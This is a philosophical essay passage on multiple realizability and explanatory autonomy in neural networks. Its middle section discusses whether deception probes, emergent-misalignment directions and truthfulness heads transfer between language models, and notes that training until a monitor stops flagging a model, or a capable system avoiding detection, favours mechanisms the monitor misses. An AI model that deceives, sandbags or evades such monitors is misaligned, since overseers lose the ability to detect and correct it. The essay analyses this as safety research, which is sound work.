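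However, ancestry only roughly predicts how much transfers. Tang and colleagues found that swapping teacher and student can greatly change the amount, even between models of the same size and architecture. They compared versions of one Pythia model saved at different points in its training, and one version passed its preference on more strongly to later versions than to a student copied from itself.

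## Whether safety findings carry over from one model to another

Safety researchers usually study one model at a time, and developers soon replace it. If researchers work out how a model represents deception, they will want to know whether the finding also holds for its successor, a larger version, or a competitor's model. Fodor and Kim disagree about such inferences from one realizer to another. In safety research, a wrong inference could leave a dangerous behavior undetected.

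### What would have to be shared

Two models can have "the same mechanism" in several senses. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five, which he calls axes of correspondence:

- Functional: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- Developmental: they appear at about the same point in training.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
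- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way, as induction heads do with the heads that supply them with information about the previous word.
- Configurational: they correspond to the same region or pattern in the weights or activations.

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Models that behave alike may not meet that standard, since their components could split the computation differently. Models that share an algorithm should have components with matching functions and relations. To share a circuit, they would also need the same kinds of parts, such as attention heads. A shared direction in activation space is a configurational match, which different circuits could produce.

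Trott tested two of the axes on attention heads that attend to the previous word, using nine Pythia seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At every size, this kind of attention rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. But the heads formed in different layers, such as layer 3 for some seeds of the smallest model and layer 4 for others.

The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds and 0.95 between sizes. These figures are limited evidence of similarity, because any two curves that start low, jump once and stay high will correlate strongly. The shared timing of the jump is better evidence. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. Still, the results suggest that a finding can carry over on one axis and fail on another. A safety team could use them to decide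 when in training to look for such a head, but would have to search for it again in each model.

### Probes and steering vectors

Most tests of transfer between models use probes or steering vectors. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, usually a weighted sum of them, to detect something such as whether the model is lying. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations to change what the model does. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

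Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (3, 1) when the model lies and (1, 1) when it is honest. The difference is (2, 0). As a probe, this difference gives the average lie a score of 6 and the average honest answer a score of 2. It can also be used as a steering vector, since adding it to the honest average gives the lying average.

Rotating the layer by 90 degrees moves the averages to (−1, 3) and (−1, 1). The old probe scores both at −2, so it no longer separates them. If we rotate the probe too, it becomes (0, 2) and the scores are 6 and 2 again. A probe can therefore fail in a new model just because the coordinates have changed, as they do between seeds. To rule this out, researchers fit a map between the two models' activations and use it to convert the probe to the new model's coordinates.

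Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### Shared directions within one base model

Transfer should be easiest between models fine-tuned from the same base model, because they start with the same coordinates. The best-studied safety example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared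 when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a common cause of misalignment in models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. According to Nadaf, they calculated a misalignment direction for each model, and the directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from its activations at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misaligned answers.

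As Nadaf points out, all of these models were fine-tuned from one released model. The result shows that different datasets changed that model in similar ways. It is weaker evidence for a general mechanism of misalignment than it first appears, because another base model might not change in the same way.

The datasets may also have been too similar. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and insecure code. The medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and code directions were nearly at right angles (−0.04). For a Qwen model, they changed only the format of the bad medical advice, rewriting it as programming exercises, and the directions from the two versions had a similarity of 0.46.

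An intervention confirmed that the difference matters. The medical Olmo model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The increase is hard to explain without knowing the effect of removing a random direction. But a safety team that relied on the insecure-code model's direction would have made the medical model give misaligned answers more often.

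This is close to Kim's jade example. Both models are misaligned in the broad sense and share a base model, yet evidence about one leads to a bad prediction about the other.

A defender of Fodor could reply that a single direction is too narrow a description. Nadaf looked for a larger structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same responses after each of two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in its activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code and sports. These subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference.

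The two studies are compatible, because two directions can be at right angles and still lie in the same subspace, just as north and east are both directions on level ground. If the directions in these studies do share a subspace, Kim could treat it as the realizer and give one account for both kinds of training. But Li and colleagues found the sharpest contrast in an Olmo model, and Nadaf studied a different model. Removing the subspace also stopped Nadaf's model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so the intervention affected more than broad misalignment.

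### From a base model to its descendants

Developers often turn a base model into several products, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions or process images. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, tested whether the attention heads that track truthfulness in a base model still do so in the models derived from it. For each head, they trained a probe to distinguish truthful from hallucinated answers, given a passage or an image, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. The scores of language models and their image-processing descendants correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98.

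The correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.64 when the researchers probed Vicuna-7B and its descendants with different datasets. Between the Vicuna family and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, they were only 0.04 to 0.08. Differences in the models' weights may explain this gap. On the researchers' measure, attention weights differed by about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, and by about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

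The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so Mistral may have such heads despite the near-zero correlation. Within a model family, however, position is a useful guide to which heads score high. Choi and colleagues strengthened the high-scoring heads in a base model's descendants, and this reduced hallucinations about as much with the base model's scores as with the descendants' own.

Further training can change what a probe detects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for ordinary truthfulness detect sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) better in base models than in chat models. The training that turns a base model into a chat model seems to make it represent sycophantic lying less like other forms of untruthfulness. A developer who tested a truth probe only on the base model could therefore overestimate how much sycophantic lying it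 would catch in the chat model.

### From small models to large ones

Models of different sizes usually have activation lists of different lengths, so even within a model family, researchers need a map to translate between them. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used two Gemma 2 models, with two billion and nine billion weights. They recorded both models' activations on the same text and fitted an affine map, which multiplies the small model's activations by a matrix A and adds a constant p. Steering vectors mapped from the small model worked in the large one. For example, a vector for mentioning dogs made the large model write about dog-catchers and fleas.

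They also compared these vectors with ones calculated directly in the large model, using multiple-choice questions about how the model would behave. On most tasks, the two kinds of vector shifted its answers in similar ways. One detail of the method is odd. The formula adds p to the steering vector, although a steering vector is a difference and the constant should cancel:

(Ax + p) − (Ay + p) = A(x − y)

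Steering with p alone would show whether the constant contributed to the effect.

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also moved steering vectors between models. According to Bello and colleagues, the study mainly used a non-linear map fitted on the same data used to calculate the steering vectors, and its results with affine maps were mixed or negative. Success under those conditions is weaker evidence of shared structure. A flexible map fitted on examples of the behavior could learn how the second model represents that behavior, much as the most flexible maps between networks and algorithms can themselves supply the answers they are meant to find in the network.

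### Across families

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran a more demanding test with six models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo). They fitted rotations between the models using 600 neutral sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, so the maps contained no information about the properties the probes would detect. The table shows results for average-difference probes, like the one in the two-number example.

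| What the probe detects | AUC of a probe from the same model | AUC of a transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Difficulty of math problems | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Truthfulness of statements | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Whether the model will give in to the user's bias | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The first three properties depend only on the text, but the last also depends on the model, because the same prompt may sway one model and not another. Agreement between models on which prompts swayed them was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more heavily tuned kind of probe did worse on this task, falling from 0.82 to 0.62.

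For safety, this difference matters more than the high scores. A model has to represent much of a prompt's content to understand it, so it is not very surprising that models from different families represent unsafe prompts similarly. Whether a model will deceive its users, however, is a fact about that model rather than the prompt.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested whether a probe for detecting lies carries over between families of small models. To avoid fitting a map between models, he described each internal state by its similarity to the same model's states on a set of reference inputs. A probe trained on one family detected lies in two others with an average AUC of 0.933, which fell to 0.821 when the method of getting the model to lie also changed.

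The second figure is more informative. Most of the lies came from prompts that set up a role-play, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so a probe could score well by recognizing role-play. Nyoma warns that the probe in a related experiment within one model may have learned this difference in format rather than deception. The same problem may explain some of the drop to 0.821.

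Other probes transfer poorly even within the same model. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that a deception probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tasks, but only 0.606 on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. New probes restricted to the same 100 dimensions scored 0.869 or higher on all three tasks. Those dimensions contained the information needed for all three tasks, but the original probe had learned a direction that didn't work for every kind of deception. When a probe fails in a new model, it may therefore be because the probe was already too narrow in the original model.

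Detecting a property is also easier than controlling it. When Nyoma added the deception direction to honest runs, the model produced incoherent text instead of lies, and subtracting it from deceptive runs did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts. Alpman and Altun limited their study to detection because early attempts to insert rotated states into another model had failed. However, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) did transfer steering vectors between model families in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Still, a probe working on a second model does not by itself show that the model uses the detected direction in the same way, or at all.

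### What a fitted map shows

A rotation preserves all the distances and angles between states, so it can't rearrange one model's representations to suit another's. If a rotation fitted on neutral text carries a probe from one model to another, the property it detects must therefore have a similar place among the other things that both models represent. Alpman and Altun also tested more flexible maps, which can rearrange representations. Several of these matched the second model's activations more closely than rotations did, but carried the probes across less well. How closely a map fits is therefore a poor guide to whether a safety finding will transfer.

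Layers in different models don't correspond one to one either. Sudakov and colleagues trained maps to reconstruct a layer of one model from the layers of another, using 42 ordered pairs of models from three families. The best maps drew on a band of layers, and restricting them to a single layer made the match worse. On Trott's positional axis, these models match only roughly. When the researchers used the maps to transfer hallucination probes between models, the average AUC was between 0.66 and 0.69.

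Each pair of models had its own trained map because activation spaces may differ between models. This is very close to Kim's local reduction. A rule such as "the model is representing an unsafe prompt when this combination of activations is high" holds within one model, and researchers have to fit and check a new map before applying the rule to another.

Fodor could answer that the translations would not work if the models had nothing in common. Alpman and Altun provide a way to test how much they share. They moved probes from one model to a second and then to a third, fitting the two rotations on different sentences. If all the models shared one structure, two steps should work about as well as moving the probes directly from the first model to the third. In the median case, the two-step transfer kept 95.7% to 99.9% of the direct transfer's advantage over guessing, depending on the task,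 but in the worst case it kept only 47.1%. Most of the models seem to share enough structure for Fodor to claim that they form a kind that extends across model families, though a safety team could not assume a new model belongs to it.

### Does multiple realizability limit mechanistic safety work?

Some safety researchers doubt that mechanistic findings about safety will carry over from one model to another. They argue that mechanistic work assumes that the internal structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's methods to remain useful, and that people can make reliable safety claims from that structure. They cite the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found as evidence against these assumptions, and they expect the problem to grow if advanced systems can alter their own designs. Research on monitoring also suggests that a model's harmful behavior can persist while the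 activations that accompany it change.

A more general theory would not fully solve the problem of carrying safety findings from one model to another. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, both typically sort a list of n items in a number of steps proportional to n log n, but they can run at different speeds on real processors because they use memory differently. A theory that covers every system leaves out such details, and some of them may matter for safety. The critics therefore propose using AI tools to adapt general insights to each new system, which in Kim's terms would automate local reduction.

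The usual reply appeals to universality, because unusual realizers hardly matter if ordinary training rarely produces them. If universality is mostly false, Olah and colleagues wrote in a passage Trott quotes, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year." They also described a middle case, in which some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch. The results on probes and misalignment directions fit this middle case best.

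Evidence for universality shows that ordinary models converge on similar realizers when nothing in training selects against a particular mechanism. It offers little reassurance when developers train a model until a monitor stops flagging it, or when a capable system tries to avoid detection. Both situations favor realizers that the monitor misses, so realizers that were previously only possible can become actual.

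### What a claim about a new model would need

Suppose a developer wants to use an older model's deception probe on its successor. The developer would need to test the probe on examples of the successor lying and being honest, in prompts of the same format, that were not used to fit the map between the two models. Successful transfer on unsafe prompts would not be enough, because deception depends on what the successor does. The probe should also work on kinds of deception that were not in its training data, and outperform a classifier that uses only the text.

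A claim that the successor deceives by the same mechanism as the older model needs more evidence. Changing the corresponding part of the successor should change its behavior as predicted, and changing a random part of the same size should not. Researchers would have to repeat these tests after further training, even if the successor descends directly from the older model. If the training might have rewarded the model for avoiding the probe, they would also need evidence of deception that doesn't depend on the probe.

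Having to check a transferred probe on the second model reduces how much work the older finding saves. Alpman and Altun compared transferred probes with new ones trained on a few labelled examples from the second model. The new probes matched the transferred ones with four or fewer examples for unsafe prompts, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for math problems. A developer who has collected enough examples to check a transferred probe properly may therefore have enough to train a new one. The developer could still use the older model to decide what to look for, and use its probe as a temporary monitor while collecting those examples.

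## High-level variables as natural kinds and as explanations

A natural kind has to support many predictions about its members, whereas a probe that works on a second model supports only one prediction about that model. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of diethyl ether. A chemist who measures the boiling point, melting point or electrical conductivity of one pure sample knows it for every other pure sample. High-level variables in networks, such as "the pairs match", might be kinds in this sense or just convenient labels for mixed collections of states.

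### Kim's test, within one network and across several

In the hand-built network that compares two pairs, the variable "the first pair differs" covers two states of the units H1 and H2, (1,0) and (0,1). Kim would ask whether observing one state helps us predict anything about the other beyond what follows from the variable's definition.

The network makes an error when both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other, and this error provides a fair test. If we had seen it only when H1 was active, we would predict the same error when H2 is active, and we would be right, because everything after the first layer depends only on H1 + H2.

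A prediction about damage fails, though. Suppose the first pair differs, the second matches, and we switch off H1. The state (1,0) becomes (0,0), and the answer changes from no to yes. The state (0,1) and its answer don't change. Someone who experimented only on (1,0) would wrongly conclude that the network can't detect a differing pair without H1. So the variable passes Kim's test for one property and fails it for another, as Block's view would lead us to expect.

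The variable supports fewer predictions across networks. If we replaced 0.99 with 0.9 in the output unit, the network would still be right on all inputs of 0 and 1. It would make the same type of error as before, but at a different threshold, when one difference was more than 19 times the other. A trained network that compares the pairs in rotated coordinates might not make this error at all. Kim could reasonably say that "the first pair differs" is a kind within one network, but across networks is only a concept that applies to all of them.

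### Clusters of properties

Richard Boyd proposed a looser standard, which Millikan quotes. On his account, a kind can be a cluster of properties that occur together because some of them favour the presence of others, because an underlying mechanism maintains them, or both. A member can lack some of the properties, just as a Manx cat is still a cat without a tail.

Induction heads are a plausible cluster of this sort, since they combine an attention pattern, copying and reliance on an earlier head. To meet Boyd's account, these properties must occur together in many models, and something must keep them together.

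Training could be that mechanism. In the Pythia models, some heads lost their roles in the name task during training and others took over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A more direct test would disrupt one property of the cluster in a partly trained network, continue training, and check whether the original combination returns. If the network regained its accuracy with a different combination of properties, training would be maintaining task performance rather than the cluster.

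Millikan thinks that a mechanism inside each individual cannot fully explain why members of a kind are alike. In a species, homeostasis works on the gene pool, where it keeps out mutations that don't fit with the genes already there. This is why cats resemble one another. Self-repair in a damaged network happens inside one individual, so it doesn't explain why separately trained networks should be alike.

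### Shared training as a shared history

Millikan distinguishes eternal kinds from historical ones. Samples of an eternal kind, such as silver, are alike because of their inner nature, wherever and whenever they occur. Members of a historical kind are alike because something copied them from one another or from the same model, or because the same ongoing environment produced them. Millikan's example is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. All the cars came from one plan and the same or similar machines, and the fenders of cars kept outdoors tended to rust long before the rest of the body. Generalizations about historical kinds have exceptions because copying is imperfect and environments change.

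On this view, sharing a functional organization is not enough to make things one kind. If engineers built intelligent robots without copying the design from humans, human psychology and robot psychology would be separate sciences, even if the same functional description fitted both. David Papineau and Graham Macdonald suggested that selection explains how different mechanisms come to have the same effect. Millikan accepts this but replies that selection gives no reason to expect the mechanisms to be similar in other ways. Fish, penguins and otters swim with very similar motions but use entirely different bones and muscles. If Millikan is right, training two networks to produce the same outputs is not enough to put them in one kind.

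Shared training is an obvious candidate for the relevant history, and it comes in degrees. Models fine-tuned from one base model are copies of it with small changes. Models that differ only in their seed share the same text and training program but are not copies of each other. Models from different developers have less in common, although they may share published designs and some training text.

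Some of the evidence follows this order. Student models picked up a teacher model's favourite animal far more reliably when both came from the same model than when they shared only an architecture. The attention heads that track truthfulness had similar scores across the Vicuna family, but the unrelated Mistral model did not show this pattern. However, models with a shared history also have similar weights, so Kim could explain the same results by structure alone.

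Researchers would need networks with similar mechanisms and unrelated histories to separate the two explanations. The arithmetic networks come fairly close. Several research groups trained different designs to do modular addition, in one case from pictures of letters, and the networks they analyzed used waves. A shared body of text can't explain this similarity, although the groups did use similar training methods. If networks trained by very different methods also used waves, adding with waves would be more like silver than like a Valiant. The directions associated with misalignment are better candidates for a historical kind, since they varied with the fine-tuning data even when the base model was the same.

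### Giving up natural kinds

Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, propose that the special sciences can do without natural kinds and keep relative autonomy. They replace natural kinds with scientific kinds, which are arbitrary but exist. Their extreme example is Michael Devitt's "grugru", defined as anything that is an acid, a river or a bachelor. The category is arbitrary, but acids, rivers and bachelors are all real. On their view, a scientific law describes a model that matches some aspect of the world under certain background conditions, and the law has exceptions when those conditions fail.

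Todorović and Bregant apply their proposal to Gresham's law. In the early 1390s the Duchess of Brabant set up a mint to produce coins that looked like the Count of Flanders's but contained slightly less metal. Anyone who could tell the coins apart could melt down the Count's, recoin the metal as the Duchess's, and keep the difference. They conclude that the law holds only for metal money, and therefore has one type of realizer, because nobody can do this with shells or checks. This seems too narrow, since in Loewer's example Germans hoarded gold while paper money stayed in circulation. At most, the hoarded money has to be metal. However, their general proposal doesn't depend on Gresham's law.

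Evidence that a network's variables depend on researchers' choices favours this view. Méloux and colleagues found 45,543 consistent readings of one tiny network. If further tests never reduced that number, each reading would be a scientific kind in this sense, a pattern that exists in the network but that researchers need not single out. Sometimes the network constrains the choice more. In the hand-built network, the way the next layer handled the state (1,1) favoured one rule for classifying the first pair over another.

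An arbitrary kind also doesn't support predictions. If we group acids and bachelors into one kind, learning that one acid is corrosive gives us no reason to expect anything of the bachelors. Todorović and Bregant can answer that we can tell from the background conditions where predictions will hold, but scientists often have to look at a lower level to find those conditions. The autonomy that remains is then very close to Kim's local reduction.

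### When details make no difference

A variable may give a good explanation even if it is not a natural kind. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, describes when an explanation can leave out lower-level detail. His main example is Yablo's bird that pecks at anything red. The exact shade of a target matters because some shades are red and others are not, but once we know that the target is red, the shade makes no further difference to whether the bird pecks. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance.

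We can write the condition as a formula. Let x be a detailed state and τ(x) the high-level value it corresponds to. Let E(x) be the effect that follows when an experimenter sets the state to x and holds everything else fixed. The details are conditionally irrelevant to the effect if, for all states x and x′ under consideration,

τ(x) = τ(x′) implies E(x) = E(x′)

Woodward adds that the high-level variable and the details must each make a difference to the effect when nothing else is held fixed. Otherwise the color of a network's server would trivially count as conditionally irrelevant to the network's answers.

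This is a much stronger condition than multiple realization, which requires only that some high-level value has more than one realizer. *Autonomy generalised* (Robertson, 2021) discusses a case that shows the difference. A total cholesterol level of 200 could be 150 units of the low-density type and 50 of the high-density type, or 100 of each. Low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol inhibits it, so two people with the same total can face different risks. A doctor still needs to know which realizer of the total a patient has, so multiple realization alone is no reason to ignore the realizers.

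### Conditional irrelevance and causal abstraction

The condition for causal abstraction was

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

with the network on the left and the circuit on the right. Consider only interventions that set H1 and H2, and look only at the final answer. The circuit contains no H1 or H2, only B1, which records whether the first pair matches. The right-hand side can therefore depend on x only through τ(x). If two states have the same value of B1, the network's translated answers must be the same too. So causal abstraction implies conditional irrelevance, with the translated answer as the effect.

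The reverse is almost true. If the details are conditionally irrelevant, there is some function g such that E(x) = g(τ(x)), and a circuit that uses g as its mechanism will satisfy the abstraction condition for these interventions. But researchers who test for causal abstraction choose the circuit in advance, so g has to be the function they chose. If a network always gave the opposite of the circuit's answer, the details could still be irrelevant, but the circuit would not be an abstraction of the network. For an algorithm with several steps, the details must also be irrelevant to each intermediate variable, not just to the final answer.

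Interchange intervention accuracy can therefore be low either because the low-level details matter or because the algorithm combines the right variables in the wrong way. Researchers could tell these causes apart by replacing a state with another that has the same high-level value. If the output changes, the details matter.

Both conditions depend on which effect we choose. Suppose the second pair matches, and we want to know which weights will change if the network trains on this example. An inactive ReLU unit passes back no error signal, so in the state (1,0) the weights into and out of H1 can change and those of H2 can't. In the state (0,1) the reverse is true. The difference between the states is therefore relevant to what the network learns, even though it is irrelevant to the network's answer.

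Both conditions also depend on the range of interventions. The original translation rule classifies both (0,0) and (1,1) as "same", but they lead to opposite answers, so including (1,1) makes both conditions fail. Large inputs cause a similar problem. If the second pair differs by 1, the network answers yes when the first pair also differs by 1 and no when it differs by 300, although both values count as "differs".

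### Autonomy by degrees

Woodward allows for such exceptions by weakening the condition so that it needs to hold only for almost all states, or for those most likely to occur. Robertson builds degrees into the definition of autonomy. Let B be a high-level fact, b the detailed state that realizes it, and A another high-level fact that depends on B. Then A is autonomous from b, given B, if b matters on its own but

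P(A | B & b) ≈ P(A | B)

The relation is exact if no realizer of B behaves unusually. Robertson illustrates the inexact case with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally at a fixed speed, and we can usually predict its position without tracking every cell. The prediction fails if debris is about to hit the glider. We can often make the relation exact by adding a background condition, such as "no debris nearby" or, in the pair-comparison network, "neither difference is more than 199 times the other".

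Robertson also gives a physical example with the same form as causal abstraction. A detailed description of a gas changes according to a law U, and a simplified description according to a law C. If P simplifies a detailed description ρ, the simplified law is autonomous when PUρ = CPρ, meaning that simplifying before or after the gas changes gives the same result. This condition concerns an undisturbed gas, whereas causal abstraction also covers interventions partway through a run. This difference matters because undisturbed runs of the hand-built network never produce the state (1,1), so we could not detect the problem with the original rule from probabilities estimated on them.

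A high-level fact can be autonomous from detailed states, from the laws governing them, or from the whole theory containing those laws. The ideal gas law is autonomous in the widest sense, because physicists can derive it from either classical or quantum mechanics. In a network, we can treat activations as the detailed states, weights as the laws, and the architecture as the theory. An ordinary test of causal abstraction examines one trained network, so it can establish autonomy only from activations. Showing autonomy from weights or architecture requires comparing networks, and Fodor's position depends on that comparison.

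Robertson applies autonomy to particular facts rather than to whole sciences. Biologists can explain without quantum mechanics why European robins migrate, but they need it to explain how the birds navigate. Similarly, a network's answers may be autonomous from its weights while its response to damage is not.

### Which level is the cause?

Another of Kim's arguments against higher-level causes is that if a neural state is enough to produce an action, there seems to be nothing for the mental state to cause. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that a state can be enough for an effect without causing it, because a cause has to make a difference. By this they mean that in all relevantly similar situations, the effect occurs when the cause is present and does not occur when it is absent.

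They discuss experiments in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys and predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many firing patterns can realize the same intention, and the monkey would have made the same movement if its neurons had fired in a slightly different one of these patterns. It is therefore the intention, rather than the exact pattern, that makes a difference to the movement, so the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. *The Causal Autonomy of the Special Sciences* (Menzies and List 2010) defends the more general claim that special-science properties have causal powers different from those of their realizers.

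The result depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. Suppose the first pair in our network is (1, 0) and the second pair matches. If the alternatives include (0, 1), the state (1, 0) makes no difference by this test, because the answer would still have been no. But getting to (0, 1) requires changing both inputs. If only the smallest changes count, the alternatives are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which both give the answer yes. The state (1, 0) then makes a difference as well, and neither level excludes the other.

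The lower-level property of H1 + H2 being above zero also passes the test on either choice. The argument can therefore show that a high-level variable is a better candidate for the cause than any single realizer, but not that it is a better candidate than whatever the realizers share.

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, reaches a similar result by asking what explains a whole class of events. Sober had argued that a carcinogen explains a particular case of lung cancer at least as well as smoking does. Ross agrees that the carcinogen is a cause of that case but points out that it explains only some of the cases in a population, while smoking explains most. Smoking also gives wider control, because someone who stops smoking avoids all of its carcinogens at once.

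Ross sees several problems with the reductionist option of listing every lower-level cause. Scientists rarely explain things this way, and for the eye disease retinitis pigmentosa the list would contain between 75 and 300 gene mutations. It is also unclear what it would mean to intervene on a disjunction of causes, and a list doesn't explain why such different causes have the same effect.

In networks, conditional irrelevance partly solves the problem of intervening on an "or". To make the first pair "differ", an experimenter has to set it to (1,0) or (0,1), and if the details are irrelevant, either choice will do.

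Biologists often explain a shared effect by finding a point where its different causes converge. For example, the mutations behind retinitis pigmentosa all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina. Such a point can be at any level, so Ross rejects both strict autonomy and strict reductionism. In the hand-built network, H1 and H2 converge on their sum. In a transformer, the residual stream is a natural place to look for one, because the outputs of different heads add up there.

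### Leaving out detail without multiple realization

Explanations can also omit irrelevant detail when a kind has only one realizer. Haug (2011) distinguished two kinds of abstraction to show this in *Abstraction and Explanatory Relevance*, and later developed the distinction in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*. One kind, such as moving from "scarlet" to "red", keeps the same dimensions of color but allows a wider range of values, so the description covers more things. The other, such as moving from "colored" to "has a hue", drops brightness and saturation but still covers exactly the same things, if we set aside grays.

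Haug applies this to Putnam's example of a square peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, that won't go through a round hole one inch across. A reductionist could list every microscopic structure such a peg might have. The list would cover the same pegs as "square and rigid", but it would include details of chemical bonds and the angles between them, which don't matter once we know the peg's shape and that it is rigid. So Haug thinks the ordinary explanation, in terms of shape and rigidity, is better even if the list is complete.

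So if the universality hypothesis were true and every network used the same circuit for a task, Fodor would lose his argument from multiple realization, but an explanation in terms of the algorithm could still be better because it leaves out irrelevant variables. The seven-variable circuit, for instance, omits the network's second hidden layer. The case for the variable B1 is weaker because Haug counts taking a sum as abstraction within the same dimensions, and B1 only indicates whether the sum H1 + H2 is zero.

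An explanation can also leave out too much detail. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that criteria like Woodward's recommend explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are almost empty. Woodward discusses one of Franklin-Hall's examples, a pigeon that pecks if it sees red, if someone tickles it or if someone stimulates its brain. A single variable for "red or tickled or stimulated" would make all further detail irrelevant to whether the pigeon pecks. Similarly, the variable "exactly one pair differs" makes everything else in our network irrelevant to its answer, but this variable is little more than the answer itself.

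Woodward replies that we should not merge variables that can change independently. An experimenter can tickle the pigeon without changing the target's color, and change the first pair without changing the second. A model with separate variables, unlike one with a single merged variable, predicts what happens in each case.

### Reduction and autonomy together

A reductionist can accept almost all of this and add that the lower level explains why the details are irrelevant. In the hand-built network, (1,0) and (0,1) have the same effect because H1 and H2 have identical outgoing weights. This explanation also answers Ross's question about why different causes have the same effect, which a list of realizers alone could not.

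Woodward agrees that lower-level physics can itself show which details are irrelevant. He claims only that a high-level explanation is no worse than a complete lower-level one when the details are conditionally irrelevant, not that it is better. He also insists that an explanation has to show how the effect depends on its causes, so it isn't enough that a derivation exists in principle. For example, Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows.

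This defence of high-level explanations works less well for networks than for economics. Nobody can derive stock prices from particle physics, but a researcher can print out every multiplication that a network performs. A printout of one run does not show what would have happened under different conditions, but the fact that two outgoing weights are equal does. So the best lower-level explanation selects the same differences as the high-level one.

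Functional reduction and explanatory autonomy can therefore both hold. Robertson argues more generally that autonomy neither requires reduction nor rules it out. The hand-built network has both. In the trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used rotations to find variables that controlled the answer almost perfectly, but they did not explain how the weights computed those variables. That is good evidence of autonomy before anyone has carried out a reduction. Cholesterol is the opposite case, because biologists can explain its effects through its two types, but the types still matter once the total is known.

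Fodor's stronger claims are harder to defend. He wrote that what the physical descriptions have in common is "entirely irrelevant" to the truth of special-science generalizations. Conditional irrelevance is a weaker claim, because the details matter until we fix the high-level value. The high-level explanation also isn't clearly better once Kim has found what fills the role, since "the first pair differs" and "H1 + H2 is above zero" then identify the same states. It has an advantage only if it also covers networks in which something else fills the role. For those networks, Kim would again ask whether observations of one support predictions about another.
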